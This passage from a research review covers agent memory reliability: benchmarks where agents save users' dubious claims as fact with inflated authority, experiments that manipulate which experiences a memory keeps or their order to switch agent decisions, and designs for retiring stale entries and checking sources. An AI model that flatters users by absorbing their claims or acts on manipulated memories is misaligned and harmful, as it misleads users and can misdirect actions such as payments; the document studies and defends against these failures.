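Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied how such notes affect later conversations. Their benchmark, PASB, combines 100 claims with four phrasings (an opinion, a signed note, a statement of fact or a procedure) and four ways of spreading the claim over a five-turn chat, for a total of 1,600 tasks. After each chat, the researchers wiped the conversation and asked three questions in a new one, so the claim could reach it only through the agent's own notes. They tested sixteen models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

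In one task, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. In the new chat, the user asks for a beginner's guide for clients with cluttered rooms and does not mention the method. A judging model scored whether the answers agreed with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. The study's main measure is the average of those four failure rates.

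Mao and colleagues report that notes gave the claim more authority than the user did in 38.8% of runs and dropped its attribution in 25.0%. For instance, when both frameworks saved the same opinion, the OpenClaw note presented it as part of the user's background and philosophy. These percentages are hard to convert into a number of faulty notes because the overstatement rate and the save rate must count different things. Among runs where the agent agreed to remember or apply the claim, the overstatement rate was 75.2%, but the agent saved the claim in only 68.6%.

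The effect on later answers is clearer. The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. Models often side with a claim even when they have no note of it, which explains the 35.6%. The researchers did not decide at random which runs would save the claim, and a claim that a model finds convincing enough to save might also convince it later. But the gap is still 28.4 points between runs of the same task.

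Newer models fail much less often overall. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. But across the newest models from four developers, the failure rate was still 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without one. These models challenge dubious claims more often during the chat, but claims they have saved can still mislead them.

Mao and colleagues also tested remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. After two turns in which the user asked the agent to correct or delete its note, the failure rate under Hermes-Agent fell from 35.3% to 29.9%, although 75.2% of the saved claims were still in the notes. Since only the notes carried over to the later chat, better wording probably explains much of the drop. This suggests that a note can keep a dubious claim fairly safely if it records who made the claim and how firmly.

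A blanket instruction to treat every note as unverified did even better when the later questions stayed in the same domain, cutting the failure rate from 36.3% to 27.8%. However, the benchmark measures only the harm done by notes, not the value lost by distrusting them. A purchasing assistant that doubted a signed contract as much as an unsolicited email would get little use from either. Recording the provenance of each entry would let it rely on the contract while remaining suspicious of the email.

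### When every stored experience is genuine

An accurate note with a genuine source can still mislead, depending on what the memory keeps beside it. For *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) built 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a manipulated version of the same situation. An agent turned past experiences into memory and then chose an action. The researchers counted only questions that the agent answered correctly both without memory and with the clean memory, then measured how often the manipulated memory switched the answer to the wrong one they had chosen in advance. The table gives the range across six models for three manipulations that used no false experiences.

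| What changed | What stayed the same | Switched, multiple choice | Switched, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context showing where a policy applies | Authenticity of every experience | 46.9–71.3% | 51.7–75.3% |
| Which experiences the memory kept | Pool of candidates and how many it kept | 52.4–84.3% | 66.0–91.3% |
| Order in which the model processed them | The experiences and the update procedure | 37.1–95.1% | 43.2–91.1% |

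The selection results support the archivists' objection to keeping single items. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the right action on 28.8% of questions when its memory came from the manipulated selection and on 96.2% when it came from the whole pool. Claude-Sonnet-5 scored 47.6% and 93.7%. The comparison shows that the discarded experiences contained what the models needed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of biased selection, because the whole pool also gave the models more evidence.

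The order of experiences matters even without an adversary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the right answer on 42.1% of questions when the order was designed to mislead, and on 77.5% when it was random. Random ordering is probably somewhat less harmful than this result suggests, because the researchers had kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the clean order. Pan and colleagues found that the effect depends on the update procedure and on which experience comes last, much as Murshed's readers tended to repeat the last value they saw. The order in which an agent reads finished memories can also matter. In one case from *MemComposer* (2026), an agent succeeded in all four attempts with five memories in one order, but in none of four when the same memories were sorted by similarity.

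Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments show what can happen under controlled conditions, not how often it happens in deployed systems. To carry out any of the three manipulations, an outsider would need some influence over which experiences an agent keeps or when it processes them. Still, checking each experience for authenticity would catch none of these manipulations. A-MemGuard, a defence designed for agent memory, reduced the switch rate for misleading order from 56.8% to 21.4% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash but left the rate for biased selection at about 69%.

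A provenance record can help here if it covers more than the surviving sources. PROV records what an activity used, but a designer would have to add the order of processing and the candidates that the memory system did not select. An auditor could then rerun the step in another order, or with all the candidates, and see whether the agent still reached the same conclusion.

### Facts about the wrong person

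Knowing who supplied a fact does not tell you whom the fact is about. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) examines the text that a memory gives a model before the model answers. In the paper, a "misattributed" fact is one about a different person with the same name, not one with the wrong source. A late memory is one that arrives after the model has started processing its input.

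In a synthetic test with 1,200 requests, a memory that correctly replaced old values never showed the model an outdated one, but 12.1% of its results still included a fact about a different person with the same name. All 145 errors came from the 223 requests with an ambiguous name. Restricting the search to facts about the person in the conversation eliminated the errors, but the memory then found only 2.0% of the requested facts about anyone else. A less strict rule scored each candidate by whether that person was taking part in the conversation, had links to a participant, or had come up recently. It reduced the error rate to 3.2% and still found 98.5% of the facts about third parties.

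The gentler rule failed on LoCoMo, a public set of long conversations in which some speakers share a first name. When Deng and Sinchaisri pooled ten conversations in one store, 54.3% of the results for questions about those speakers included a fact from a namesake's conversation. The store had filed two people under the single name "john", so the rule could not separate their facts.

The researchers could count these errors because they knew which conversation each fact came from. If the memory had also recorded this, it could have distinguished the two Johns, at least when the conversation a question concerned was known. Pooling conversations without that record mixes material from different origins, which respect des fonds was meant to prevent. A firm that buys from both Arden Industrial Supplies and an unrelated Arden Logistics could confuse their bank accounts in the same way.

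### Keeping the source within reach

MemOS, a memory system from 2025, wraps each memory in a unit called a MemCube, which holds the content together with metadata such as its origin and version. The metadata can then stay with the memory when the system moves or combines units. But metadata that only names a source, such as an email, doesn't preserve what the source said, so someone still has to keep the original.

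*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement of text files. One file holds the user's current details, and an index links each detail to its dated history in separate event files. The agent can read the short current file and open the history only when it needs to know how a detail came about.

Lam and colleagues propose a framework called SSGM that keeps two complete versions of memory. The agent works from an editable graph, while an append-only log preserves the original interactions. The system periodically compares the graph with the log and corrects the graph where it has drifted. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error can reach Tε after T updates. Correcting the graph every N updates limits new error to about Nε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. With a correction every 50 updates, new error after 1,000 updates is limited to about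 50ε instead of 1,000ε.

The calculation assumes that the correction works, which is hard to achieve, and Lam and colleagues report no experiments. They measure drift as one minus the similarity between the embeddings of the current memory and of the true record. This measure might detect a growing taste for chillies, but it would barely change if one digit of an account number were wrong. If the original email was a forgery, replaying the log would restore the forged number. SSGM also rejects new entries that contradict protected core facts, which could block Arden's genuine change of bank. Lam and colleagues recognise this problem but do not solve it.

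Storage is probably the smallest burden of these designs. The Arden entry takes up about 50 bytes and its provenance record perhaps a kilobyte, so records for 100,000 entries would need around 100 megabytes. Original emails with attachments take up much more, though most firms keep those anyway. Showing the records to the model is a bigger burden because it delays the answer. On Deng and Sinchaisri's hardware, adding a block of memories to the input raised the median wait for the first word of an answer from 0.33 to 1.22 seconds. A system can limit the delay by showing the model a short label ("unconfirmed email, 12 March") with a link to the full record, though that helps only if the agent follows the link when it matters.

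Privacy is harder to reconcile with a complete log. The nine-word entry contains one business fact, but the email behind it might include a mobile number and a remark about a colleague's illness. Deng and Sinchaisri warn that taking a fact out of search does not erase it, and a log that can't be changed makes erasure harder, especially when other entries derive from the deleted one. The firm could leave the email in the mailbox, subject to its deletion rules, and store only a link and a fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the email's text that would reveal any later alteration. However, the link would stop working once the email is deleted, perhaps while the assistant is still paying into the account.

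An agent may also need to rely on a file that the person asking has no right to read. When archivists move a document for security or restricted access, they can leave a separation sheet in its original place, according to the Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry on *archival integrity*. A memory could likewise show that a source exists and which department holds it without revealing its contents. Even that can reveal too much, for example when the source of an entry about an employee is a disciplinary file.

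Derived entries also need permissions. SSGM checks whether the person asking may read each entry before passing it to the model, but a profile can combine a public address with a confidential price. The cautious rule would give the profile the permissions of its most restricted source. A single confidential email could then prevent colleagues from reading any of the Arden profile. A system that traces each part of a profile to its own source can withhold the price and still show the address.

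## Retiring entries that depend on a fact that has changed

A later message can make a stored entry out of date without denying or correcting it, which *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls an implicit conflict. For example, an assistant stores the fact that a user cycles to work every day, and months later the user breaks a leg and asks how to recover. The new message does not mention commuting, so a memory that replaces an entry only when it receives a newer statement on the same subject will keep the old one. When the user then asks how to get to the office, the assistant may suggest a cycle route.

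Some implicit conflicts concern a single attribute. If a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment, both facts are about where the user lives, even though the user never mentions moving. A system can find this kind of conflict by comparing each new message with what it already holds on that attribute. Other conflicts spread from one attribute to another. A broken leg is a fact about the user's health, but it changes how the user travels. To find these conflicts, the system also has to work out what else the change affects.

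The purchasing assistant could run into the same problem. Suppose account 4471 was at the firm's own bank, so transfers to Arden arrived the same day, and the assistant had noted that it could safely pay Arden's invoices on the due date. Arden then moves to account 8820 at another bank, and transfers there take two days. Even if the assistant updates the account number, it will still pay on the due date because no message contradicted that note, and its payments will arrive late.

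### Storing the reasons for a belief

Programs that handle this kind of change existed long before language models. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores each belief together with its justifications. A justification is a set of other beliefs that jointly support the belief. The rule for keeping a belief b is:

b is in force ⇔ at least one justification of b has all its premises in force

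Observations and other starting points need no premises. Support for every other belief must lead back to them, so two beliefs cannot stay in force only because each supports the other.

The table applies the rule to four entries about Arden.

| Entry | Justifications | After Arden changes banks |
|---|---|---|
| Arden uses account 4471, a euro account at the firm's own bank | Arden's original notice | Out of force |
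| Payments to Arden arrive the same day | The account entry | Out of force |
| The assistant can pay Arden on the due date | The same-day entry | Out of force |
| Arden accepts euros | The account entry; separately, the signed contract | In force |

When the finance department records the new account, the system takes the account entry out of force and rechecks every entry that cites it. The same-day entry has no other justification, so it goes out of force too, as does the due-date entry that depends on it. The entry about euros loses one justification but stays in force because the contract still supports it. Arden's delivery address is unaffected because it never depended on the account. The system keeps the entries that are out of force and would restore them if Arden returned to account 4471.

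Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, from 1986, records the sets of starting assumptions under which each belief holds. The entry about euros would have two sets, one containing the old account and one containing the contract. The program can work out what would follow if the contract also lapsed, without repeating the whole derivation.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* that truth maintenance systems receive their dependencies explicitly. A program that derives each belief by applying a rule can easily save the premises as it goes. But an agent's memory consists of sentences, and an assistant that writes "Payments to Arden arrive the same day" may well leave out that this is because the two companies share a bank. A lineage record would show which entries the model used, but not which of them the conclusion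 depends on.

The cycling commute is even harder to handle because it depended on the user being physically able to cycle, which nobody had a reason to store. Doyle's system could express exceptions, since a justification could require that some other belief be absent ("the user cycles to work unless injured"), but someone had to think of the exception beforehand.

### How often models miss the change

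Chao and colleagues published their benchmark, also called STALE, in May 2026. It has 400 scenarios, half with same-attribute conflicts and half with spreading ones. Language models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. Each scenario places the old and new messages among 50 conversations totalling about 150,000 tokens.

The researchers asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all. In the cycling case, the direct question is whether the user still commutes by bike. The loaded question assumes the old fact is still true, for example by requesting a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an everyday request for this week's commute plan that mentions neither message. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

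| System, May 2026 | Overall | Direct: same attribute / spreading | Loaded: same attribute / spreading | Everyday: same attribute / spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 55.2 | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 |
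| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 |
| CUPMem | 68.0 | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 |

Gemini-3.1-pro was the best model without a separate memory system. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but accepted it in most of the loaded questions. Spreading conflicts were harder for it in all three forms.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. Someone with a broken leg might still want their bike serviced. In one of the paper's own examples, a user who had settled in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they might be on holiday. The scoring seems sound, since the language model that judged the answers agreed with people on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and most of its errors were rejections of good answers.

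At least one newer model has done better, though with help. In August, Sun and He ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5 and scored 73.6% (*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, 2026). Their software searched the history for relevant passages and checked each draft answer, so the score does not show what Sonnet 5 would achieve alone.

A September test is only weak evidence that models have improved, because its episodes are probably easier than the original questions. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the spreading conflicts into episodes in which an agent leaves a team, four others change the shared work, and the agent returns. Gemini-3-flash scored 70.3% with the best of the simpler memory policies and 88.8% with the TRACE method, which checks the returning agent's old entries against what changed in its absence. Gemini-3.1-pro, a later-generation model, had averaged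 only 46% on the original spreading conflicts.

### Finding the old entry without retiring it

LightMem performed best of the five existing memory systems in the STALE tests, so Chao and colleagues traced where it went wrong. When new information arrived, LightMem retrieved the three most closely related entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. But it classified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update, so it found and updated the old entry in roughly one scenario in fifty. Better search alone would have helped little, because LightMem left nearly all the outdated entries it found unchanged.

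Searches then returned the old entries alongside the new ones. For loaded questions, the top 20 search results included the new information 77.5% of the time, but LightMem still answered 99.0% of those questions wrongly. In one case, it correctly said that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. But when given a loaded question requesting Seattle neighbourhood resources for the same user, it began its answer with Seattle advice. The old Seattle entry ranked first in that search, and the best Austin entry ranked tenth.

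### How CUPMem decides what to retire

Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to identify which old entries are still valid as each new session arrives. It sorts entries into ten domains, such as "health and mobility" and "routine and transport", and divides each domain into slots, such as the user's current way of commuting.

After the conversation about the broken leg, a language model would extract the injury and assign it to the slot for the user's current health. It would compare the injury with the slot's existing entries, then add it, use it to refine or replace an entry, or change nothing. This update step handles changes to the same attribute.

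To find spreading conflicts, CUPMem gathers older entries from the domains the new information touches directly and from any others that a language model predicts it will affect. It also runs a limited search of the remaining entries, in case the model missed an affected domain. CUPMem would find the cycling entry because an injury can affect transport.

A language model then decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it stale, replace it, or mark its slot as unknown. "Unknown" applies when the old value is no longer safe to use but nothing shows what replaced it. It fits the broken leg example because the user has presumably stopped cycling but might be taking a taxi or working from home. CUPMem keeps stale entries as history, and only later evidence can retire an earlier entry.

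When CUPMem receives a question, it identifies the question's assumptions and checks them against its earlier decisions. The model then answers from the entries that are still active. A request that assumed a daily bike commute would fail the check, even if the cycling entry matched the request's wording most closely.

With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. However, the same people built the system and the test. They chose CUPMem's slots before testing and separately from the benchmark's topics, but the slots and topics largely overlap, including health, location and commuting. A memory for purchasing would need different slots, which someone would have to define.

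In an outside test by Xiong and colleagues, on a small subset of their episodes with a Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6%, ahead of TRACE at 58.9% and the best simpler policy at 33.3%. It used about two million tokens per episode, nine times as many as the simpler policies. That seems worthwhile for a change to a supplier's bank details, but not for every passing remark in a conversation.

CUPMem scored much lower on everyday requests, at 32% and 43%. Sun and He say such failures are hard to catch partly because an answer can depend on an outdated fact without stating it. A list of weekend ideas might suit Seattle without naming the city, so a checker that extracts claims from the answer finds nothing to compare with memory. In their tests, such checkers caught 44% to 100% of outdated assumptions for direct and loaded questions, but only 6% to 38% for open-ended requests.

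The StateAuditor system also works in the other direction. It lists the facts that have changed and checks whether the draft fits the current value of each. Ordinary code confirms that the quoted evidence is in memory and that the new statement is later than the old one. With this confirmation, the system scored 73.6% on STALE, compared with 68.6% for its predecessor. It scored 69.2% with the same evidence and number of model calls but no confirmation, so most of the gain came from verifying the changes.

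### Retiring entries that still hold

STALE cannshow whether a system retires too much, because all 1,200 questions concern facts that have changed. A memory that treated every old entry as out of date would get all the direct questions right and probably most of the loaded ones, but would be useless in practice.

In another test, Xiong and colleagues included episodes in which the old memory was still valid. One policy was to start with an empty memory whenever an agent returned. A Qwen model using this policy answered 96.4% of questions correctly even though it kept none of the valid information, so answer accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss. TRACE made 92.6–98.3% of the valid information available across three models and rejected 98.4–99.5% of the invalid information.

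*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measures over-invalidation, the share of cases in which a system retires any entry it should have kept. PACMI starts with a graph whose links show which entries support others and which decisions used them. When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with up to six stored entries and decides whether it is, for example, a duplicate of each one, an update to it, a contradiction of it or unrelated to it.

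If the new evidence updates an entry, PACMI marks it as superseded and follows the links from it. Entries that the superseded entry supported become "needs verification", and decisions that used them become "historical only". In the Arden example, PACMI would mark the old account as superseded, the note about same-day payment as "needs verification", and the decision to pay on the due date as "historical only". Entries that the links do not reach stay active.

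None of these labels causes PACMI to delete an entry. For a question about the present, PACMI adds 0.12 to an active entry's search score and subtracts 0.22 from a superseded entry's. For a question about the past, it favours the retired entries. If a question assumes a superseded fact, it also puts both the old and current facts in the prompt.

PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the strongest alternative. Most of the benefit came from checking the assumptions in the question, since accuracy fell from 99% to 83% without that step. Without following the links, PACMI made only 11 errors, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The test cases were small, with six old entries each, and the model nearly always received the new evidence anyway. Following links might show a clearer benefit in a larger memory.

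The over-invalidation rate was zero, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not test this measure properly. Every entry linked to the changed fact was supposed to lose its active status, so following the links could not lead PACMI to a valid entry. The experiment had no case like the entry about Arden accepting euros, which PACMI's rules would mark as needing verification because the old account supported it, even though the contract still supports it. The researchers also supplied the links by hand, which avoids the hardest part of applying truth maintenance to free text.

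StateGraph, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* in November 2026, addresses both problems. It proposes links between entries based on clues such as a shared task or the word "because". It then uses a language model to check whether the dependent entry in each link would still hold if the other entry failed and everything else stayed the same. The dependency is strict if the dependent entry would no longer hold, and weak if the other entry supports it but is not necessary for it to hold.

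When a fact changes, StateGraph retires a strictly dependent entry only if no independent support remains, as Doyle's rule requires. It flags weakly dependent entries as uncertain unless they have other support. The entry about euros would therefore stay, because the contract also supports it. StateGraph also links entries to pending actions, so a change of account could hold back a payment the assistant has already scheduled. It distinguishes temporary exceptions from lasting changes as well. For example, the user with a broken leg may be cycling again by spring.

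The researchers wrote 50 test cases and scored how well each system identified the entries affected by a change. StateGraph beat their own version of CUPMem by 6.9 percentage points for entries one step from the changed fact and by 26.0 points for those three or more steps away. It also used about a seventh as many tokens. The results are promising, but the test was small and written by the researchers, who call for larger independent evaluations.

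Until such evaluations exist, it seems safer for a system to flag a doubtful entry than to retire it. An unnecessary flag on the payment terms would take someone a few minutes to check against the contract. Wrongly retiring the terms could make the assistant pay early or miss a discount, and nobody would have a reason to look for the mistake.

### Values that need recalculating

Some entries depend on a series of facts, such as a count of how often a supplier has changed its bank account. A finance department might treat three changes in a year as a possible fraud risk. Each new change makes the stored count wrong, even if no message mentions the count.

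*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tests values of this kind with AgingBench, a benchmark of how agents' memories deteriorate over 50 to 200 sessions. An attribute, such as the user's coworking space, takes up to 30 successive values, and the agent must then give the current value, the previous one and the number of values so far. The table shows the share of correct answers from gpt-6-luna after 200 sessions, first with the full history in its context window and then with a simple search of past conversations.

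| Number of values | Full history: current / previous / count | Search: current / previous / count |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% / 92% / 92% | 97% / 93% / 69% |
| 10 | 97% / 89% / 61% | 96% / 82% / 46% |
| 20 | 94% / 78% / 17% | 53% / 21% / 0% |
| 30 | 83% / 64% / 6% | 32% / 8% / 0% |

Search fails once there are more values than one search returns. The full-history results are more surprising, because the model was given every change and still almost never counted 30 values correctly. Although the test covered only 12 simulated histories, the drop from 92% to 6% is far too large to be noise. Stronger models may count better.

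Zhu and colleagues suggest that a memory system may need to maintain such values explicitly when it writes entries. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) instead describes recalculating them when a question arrives. The model first writes a chronological trace of the relevant changes, noting any derived values whose inputs have since changed, and then answers from the trace. This needs no extra model call, but it depends on the model reading the history accurately, and the trace is limited to 250 words, which is tight for 30 changes.

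A simpler solution for Arden's bank accounts is to store each account in memory as a dated row. Ordinary code can then count the changes whenever someone asks, so the assistant never needs to store a count that could go out of date.

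## Checking an entry against its source before acting on it

Replacing and retiring entries works only if changes are reported to the memory. In the original Arden example the change was not reported, but the assistant could still have found the new account by checking the finance system just before paying. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends that agents do this generally, treating anything retrieved from memory as a hypothesis until they have re-checked it against the live environment.

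Each entry needs a link to its source so that the agent can check it. The agent reads the current version of the source and compares it with the entry. If the two agree, the agent acts on the entry. If the source gives a different value, the agent uses that value and corrects the entry. If the source no longer supports the entry and offers no replacement, the agent discards the entry or asks someone.

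### Which sources can settle the question

The check works best when the source determines the fact. For example, an entry about a service's port can link to the configuration file that sets the port. The Arden entry links to an email, and opening that email in July would only confirm that it gave the number 4471 in March. This would catch a mistake made when the entry was written, such as a wrong digit or a missing "check with accounts", but it would not reveal that Arden had changed banks. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a booking confirmation, which is still authentic and traceable after someone has cancelled the booking.

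An entry like Arden's therefore needs two links, one to the email it came from and one to wherever the current answer is kept, such as the finance department's supplier register. Checking the register would also expose a forged email, unless the forger had changed the register too.

Some entries have no source that the agent can readily check. If a user once mentioned preferring short emails, only the user knows whether that is still true, and asking every time would defeat the purpose of remembering it. If a web page has disappeared since the agent read it, the agent can no longer confirm the fact it recorded, though the fact may still be true. A saved copy would show what the page contained that day, which would help the agent find copying errors but not later changes.

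### How GitHub Copilot checks its memories

Source code suits this kind of check well, and GitHub relies on it for the memory of its coding assistant, Copilot. Copilot stores facts about a repository (a project's files and their history) with citations to the lines of code that support them. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* describes Copilot reviewing an experienced developer's change, which sets the same version number, v2.1.4, in three files. Copilot stores the fact that the three version numbers must match, along with the file and line number of each and a short reason. If a less experienced developer later updates only one of them, Copilot can point out the other two.

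At the start of a session, the software adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt, with an instruction to open the lines a memory cites before using it. If the code contradicts a memory, or the cited lines don't exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the lines support the memory and it proves useful, the agent stores it again to renew its date. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, an agent can now upvote a memory it has verified instead of storing a duplicate, and downvote an outdated one.

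Developers work on branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and abandon some of them. Copilot may therefore remember a logging convention from a branch that nobody merged into the main version. The agent checks each citation against its current branch, so such a memory should fail the check. GitHub considered a background service to track branches and clean up the store, but judged it complex and expensive, and the agent would still have had to resolve conflicts when it read the memories. Checking citations means opening a few files, which added no significant delay in GitHub's testing.

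The check still requires judgement. In the version-number example, the three lines show that the numbers match, but not that they have to. If a developer changes only one of them, the code no longer matches the memory, and an agent that assumes the code is right might discard the memory just when it is needed. The reason stored with the memory should help the agent see that the mistake is in the code.

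A model can also skip a check that it has only been told to make. GitHub promised in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) that stale or inaccurate context is "never used", but an instruction in a prompt can't guarantee that.

Since May 2026 Copilot has also remembered personal preferences, such as how a user likes to format commit messages (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026). Copilot can't confirm these against code. It may keep the user's own words as a citation, but according to GitHub's documentation, it uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies.

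### The 28-day rule

When GitHub launched the feature in January 2026, it wrote that memories expired automatically after 28 days, and it repeated this in March. By the time the documentation covered user preferences, the rule had changed so that Copilot deletes an entry after 28 days without use, and the timer may reset whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry. The practical change may be smaller than the new wording suggests, because the engineering account published with the launch already described agents storing confirmed memories again to renew their dates.

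With a timer that resets, a fact can last as long as Copilot keeps confirming it against the code. Under a fixed limit, Copilot would lose even a correct fact that it used every day, and would have to rediscover it each month. Facts that Copilot seldom needs can still expire under the resetting timer. For example, a note about a step in the yearly release would disappear about eleven months before the next release. This matters little for most facts about code, since the agent can read the code again, but a remark that exists only in memory would be lost permanently.

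Resetting the timer makes less sense for preferences. Copilot validates them by its own judgement, so it could keep renewing a mistaken preference as long as it keeps applying it. If a user asks Copilot to forget a memory, it downvotes the entry and directs them to the settings page, where they can delete it themselves, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

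### What GitHub's own tests can show

GitHub was most worried about outdated, incorrect and malicious memories, so it planted false ones in test repositories. Each contradicted the code, and its citations pointed to lines that were irrelevant or did not exist. GitHub reports that in every test case, agents checked the citations, noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories.

This is encouraging, but the account omits the number of cases and the names of the models. The false memories were also the kind that citation checks catch best. A harder test would have used a memory that cited real, relevant lines but drew the wrong conclusion from them, or one about something the code could not settle.

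GitHub also let agents build up memories from old tasks, with an unusually large share from abandoned branches, and then had Copilot review code. Memory raised precision (the share of Copilot's comments that were right) by 3% and recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%. In A/B tests, developers with memory turned on merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes, and developers without it merged 83%. Feedback on review comments was positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without.

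GitHub reports a p-value below 0.00001 for both A/B results. For a two-point difference in feedback, that implies roughly 18,000 rated comments in each group, assuming equal groups and independent ratings. Few outside researchers could run a test of that size on developers doing their ordinary work. But GitHub sells the product and chose the measures, and a developer may merge code that later turns out to be faulty. More importantly, GitHub compared checked memory with no memory, so the tests can't show how much of the benefit came from checking.

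*Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) compares checked memory with ordinary memory, though it checks memories before storing them rather than before acting on them. In this study at Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, a second agent with read-only access to the working environment tested possible memories after each task. On 40 questions about a database whose structure changed halfway through, GPT-5.4 passed 39% without memory, 70% with ordinary memory and 73% with checked memory. Over five runs, the margin of error was 16 points for ordinary memory and 5 for checked memory, so the three-point gain could be chance. Checked memory reduced the number of database queries per question from 5.6 to 4.7, excluding the work of checking.

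Checking entries after each task avoids making the user wait, but checking an entry just before using it catches any changes since the last check. For a payment, catching changes matters more than avoiding the wait, since Arden could change banks the day after an earlier check.

### When the agent can check only some entries

Copilot can check every relevant memory because each check involves opening only a few lines of code. An assistant that has to phone suppliers or take up an analyst's time must choose which entries to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how well language models make that choice.

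In the main scenario, an agent advises a software company on how to grow. It inherits six one-line memories from earlier sessions and may request the source records for two of them. According to one memory, promotional pricing raised new accounts by 31% but reduced renewals, and should not be used again. On day 76, the agent chooses which memories to check and states a provisional plan. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices for the second time, and the agent must decide what to do.

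In half the episodes, a new analysis on day 68 had found that the reported loss of renewals was an error, and the company had approved discounts in response to price competition. The memory still contained the old warning. If the agent had requested the warning's source, the archive would have returned both the original record and the correction.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each ran this version 25 times. They followed the outdated warning in 116 of 150 episodes (77.3%). Nakayashiki then kept the budget at two but replaced one of the agent's choices with the record behind the warning. Decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 of 150. Decisions also agreed with that record in all 32 episodes where the agents chose it themselves, so the models usually followed the correction once they saw it.

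In a later run, an extra record helped the agents much more when it was the critical one. They made the right decision in 24 of 150 episodes when they chose which record to check, in 35 when the experimenter gave them a random record, and in 145 when the experimenter gave them the critical one. When the warning was still valid, redirecting the check made little difference, with right decisions in 149 episodes when the agents chose for themselves and in all 150 when the check was redirected.

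The failure also appeared in a purchasing scenario much like Arden's. A memory warned against relying on a cheap supplier that had missed its delivery targets, but the supplier had since met them for two quarters. Redirecting one check raised correct decisions from 38 to 130 of 150. Nakayashiki then found that the scenario's deadline made switching suppliers look impractical. After the sentence was corrected and the scenario rerun, correct decisions rose from 36 to 146. In the growth scenario, ten other models improved from 92 to 247 correct decisions of 250. They varied widely in how often they overlooked the critical record, with Grok 4.6 overlooking it in 12% of episodes and gpt-oss-120b in all of them.

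Nakayashiki writes that "provenance availability is not provenance use". Every memory had a working link to its source, and a single request would have revealed the correction, but the agents mostly used their requests elsewhere. An earlier study by Nakayashiki found that agents tend to check the memories behind the plan they already favour, and on day 76 none of the agents given the outdated warning planned to offer a discount. The warning also seems to have discouraged checking. Agents requested that memory's source in 20.1% of episodes when it contained the warning and in 66.9% when neutral text replaced it.

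### More checks and better instructions

A larger budget helped only when it let the agents check most of the store. The table shows how often they chose the critical record, how often a random choice would have included it, and how much redirecting a check improved their decisions.

| Checks allowed, out of six | Agents chose the critical record | Random choice | Gain in correct decisions from redirecting |
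|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

The agents did worse than random choice with one or two checks, but better with four. They were evidently willing to check the warning but ranked it below other memories.

Nakayashiki also tried a label beside each memory showing the date of its latest source record. Three of the six memories had newer records, but two of those records only confirmed what the memory already held. The agents chose the critical record in 19.3% of episodes without the label and 15.3% with it. That difference could be chance, and the label may have a small benefit or a small harm. With the label, the agents more often chose one of the other memories with a newer record, which suggests that they noticed the dates but could not tell which change mattered.

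A one-sentence rule to prefer memories "that state a limit or prohibition on one of the candidate directions" worked much better. Nakayashiki tested it on a store with three such memories, only one of them outdated. With two checks, the agents chose the critical record in 99.7% of episodes instead of 10.0%, and correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A similar rule to prefer the oldest memories, tested with a single check, had no effect.

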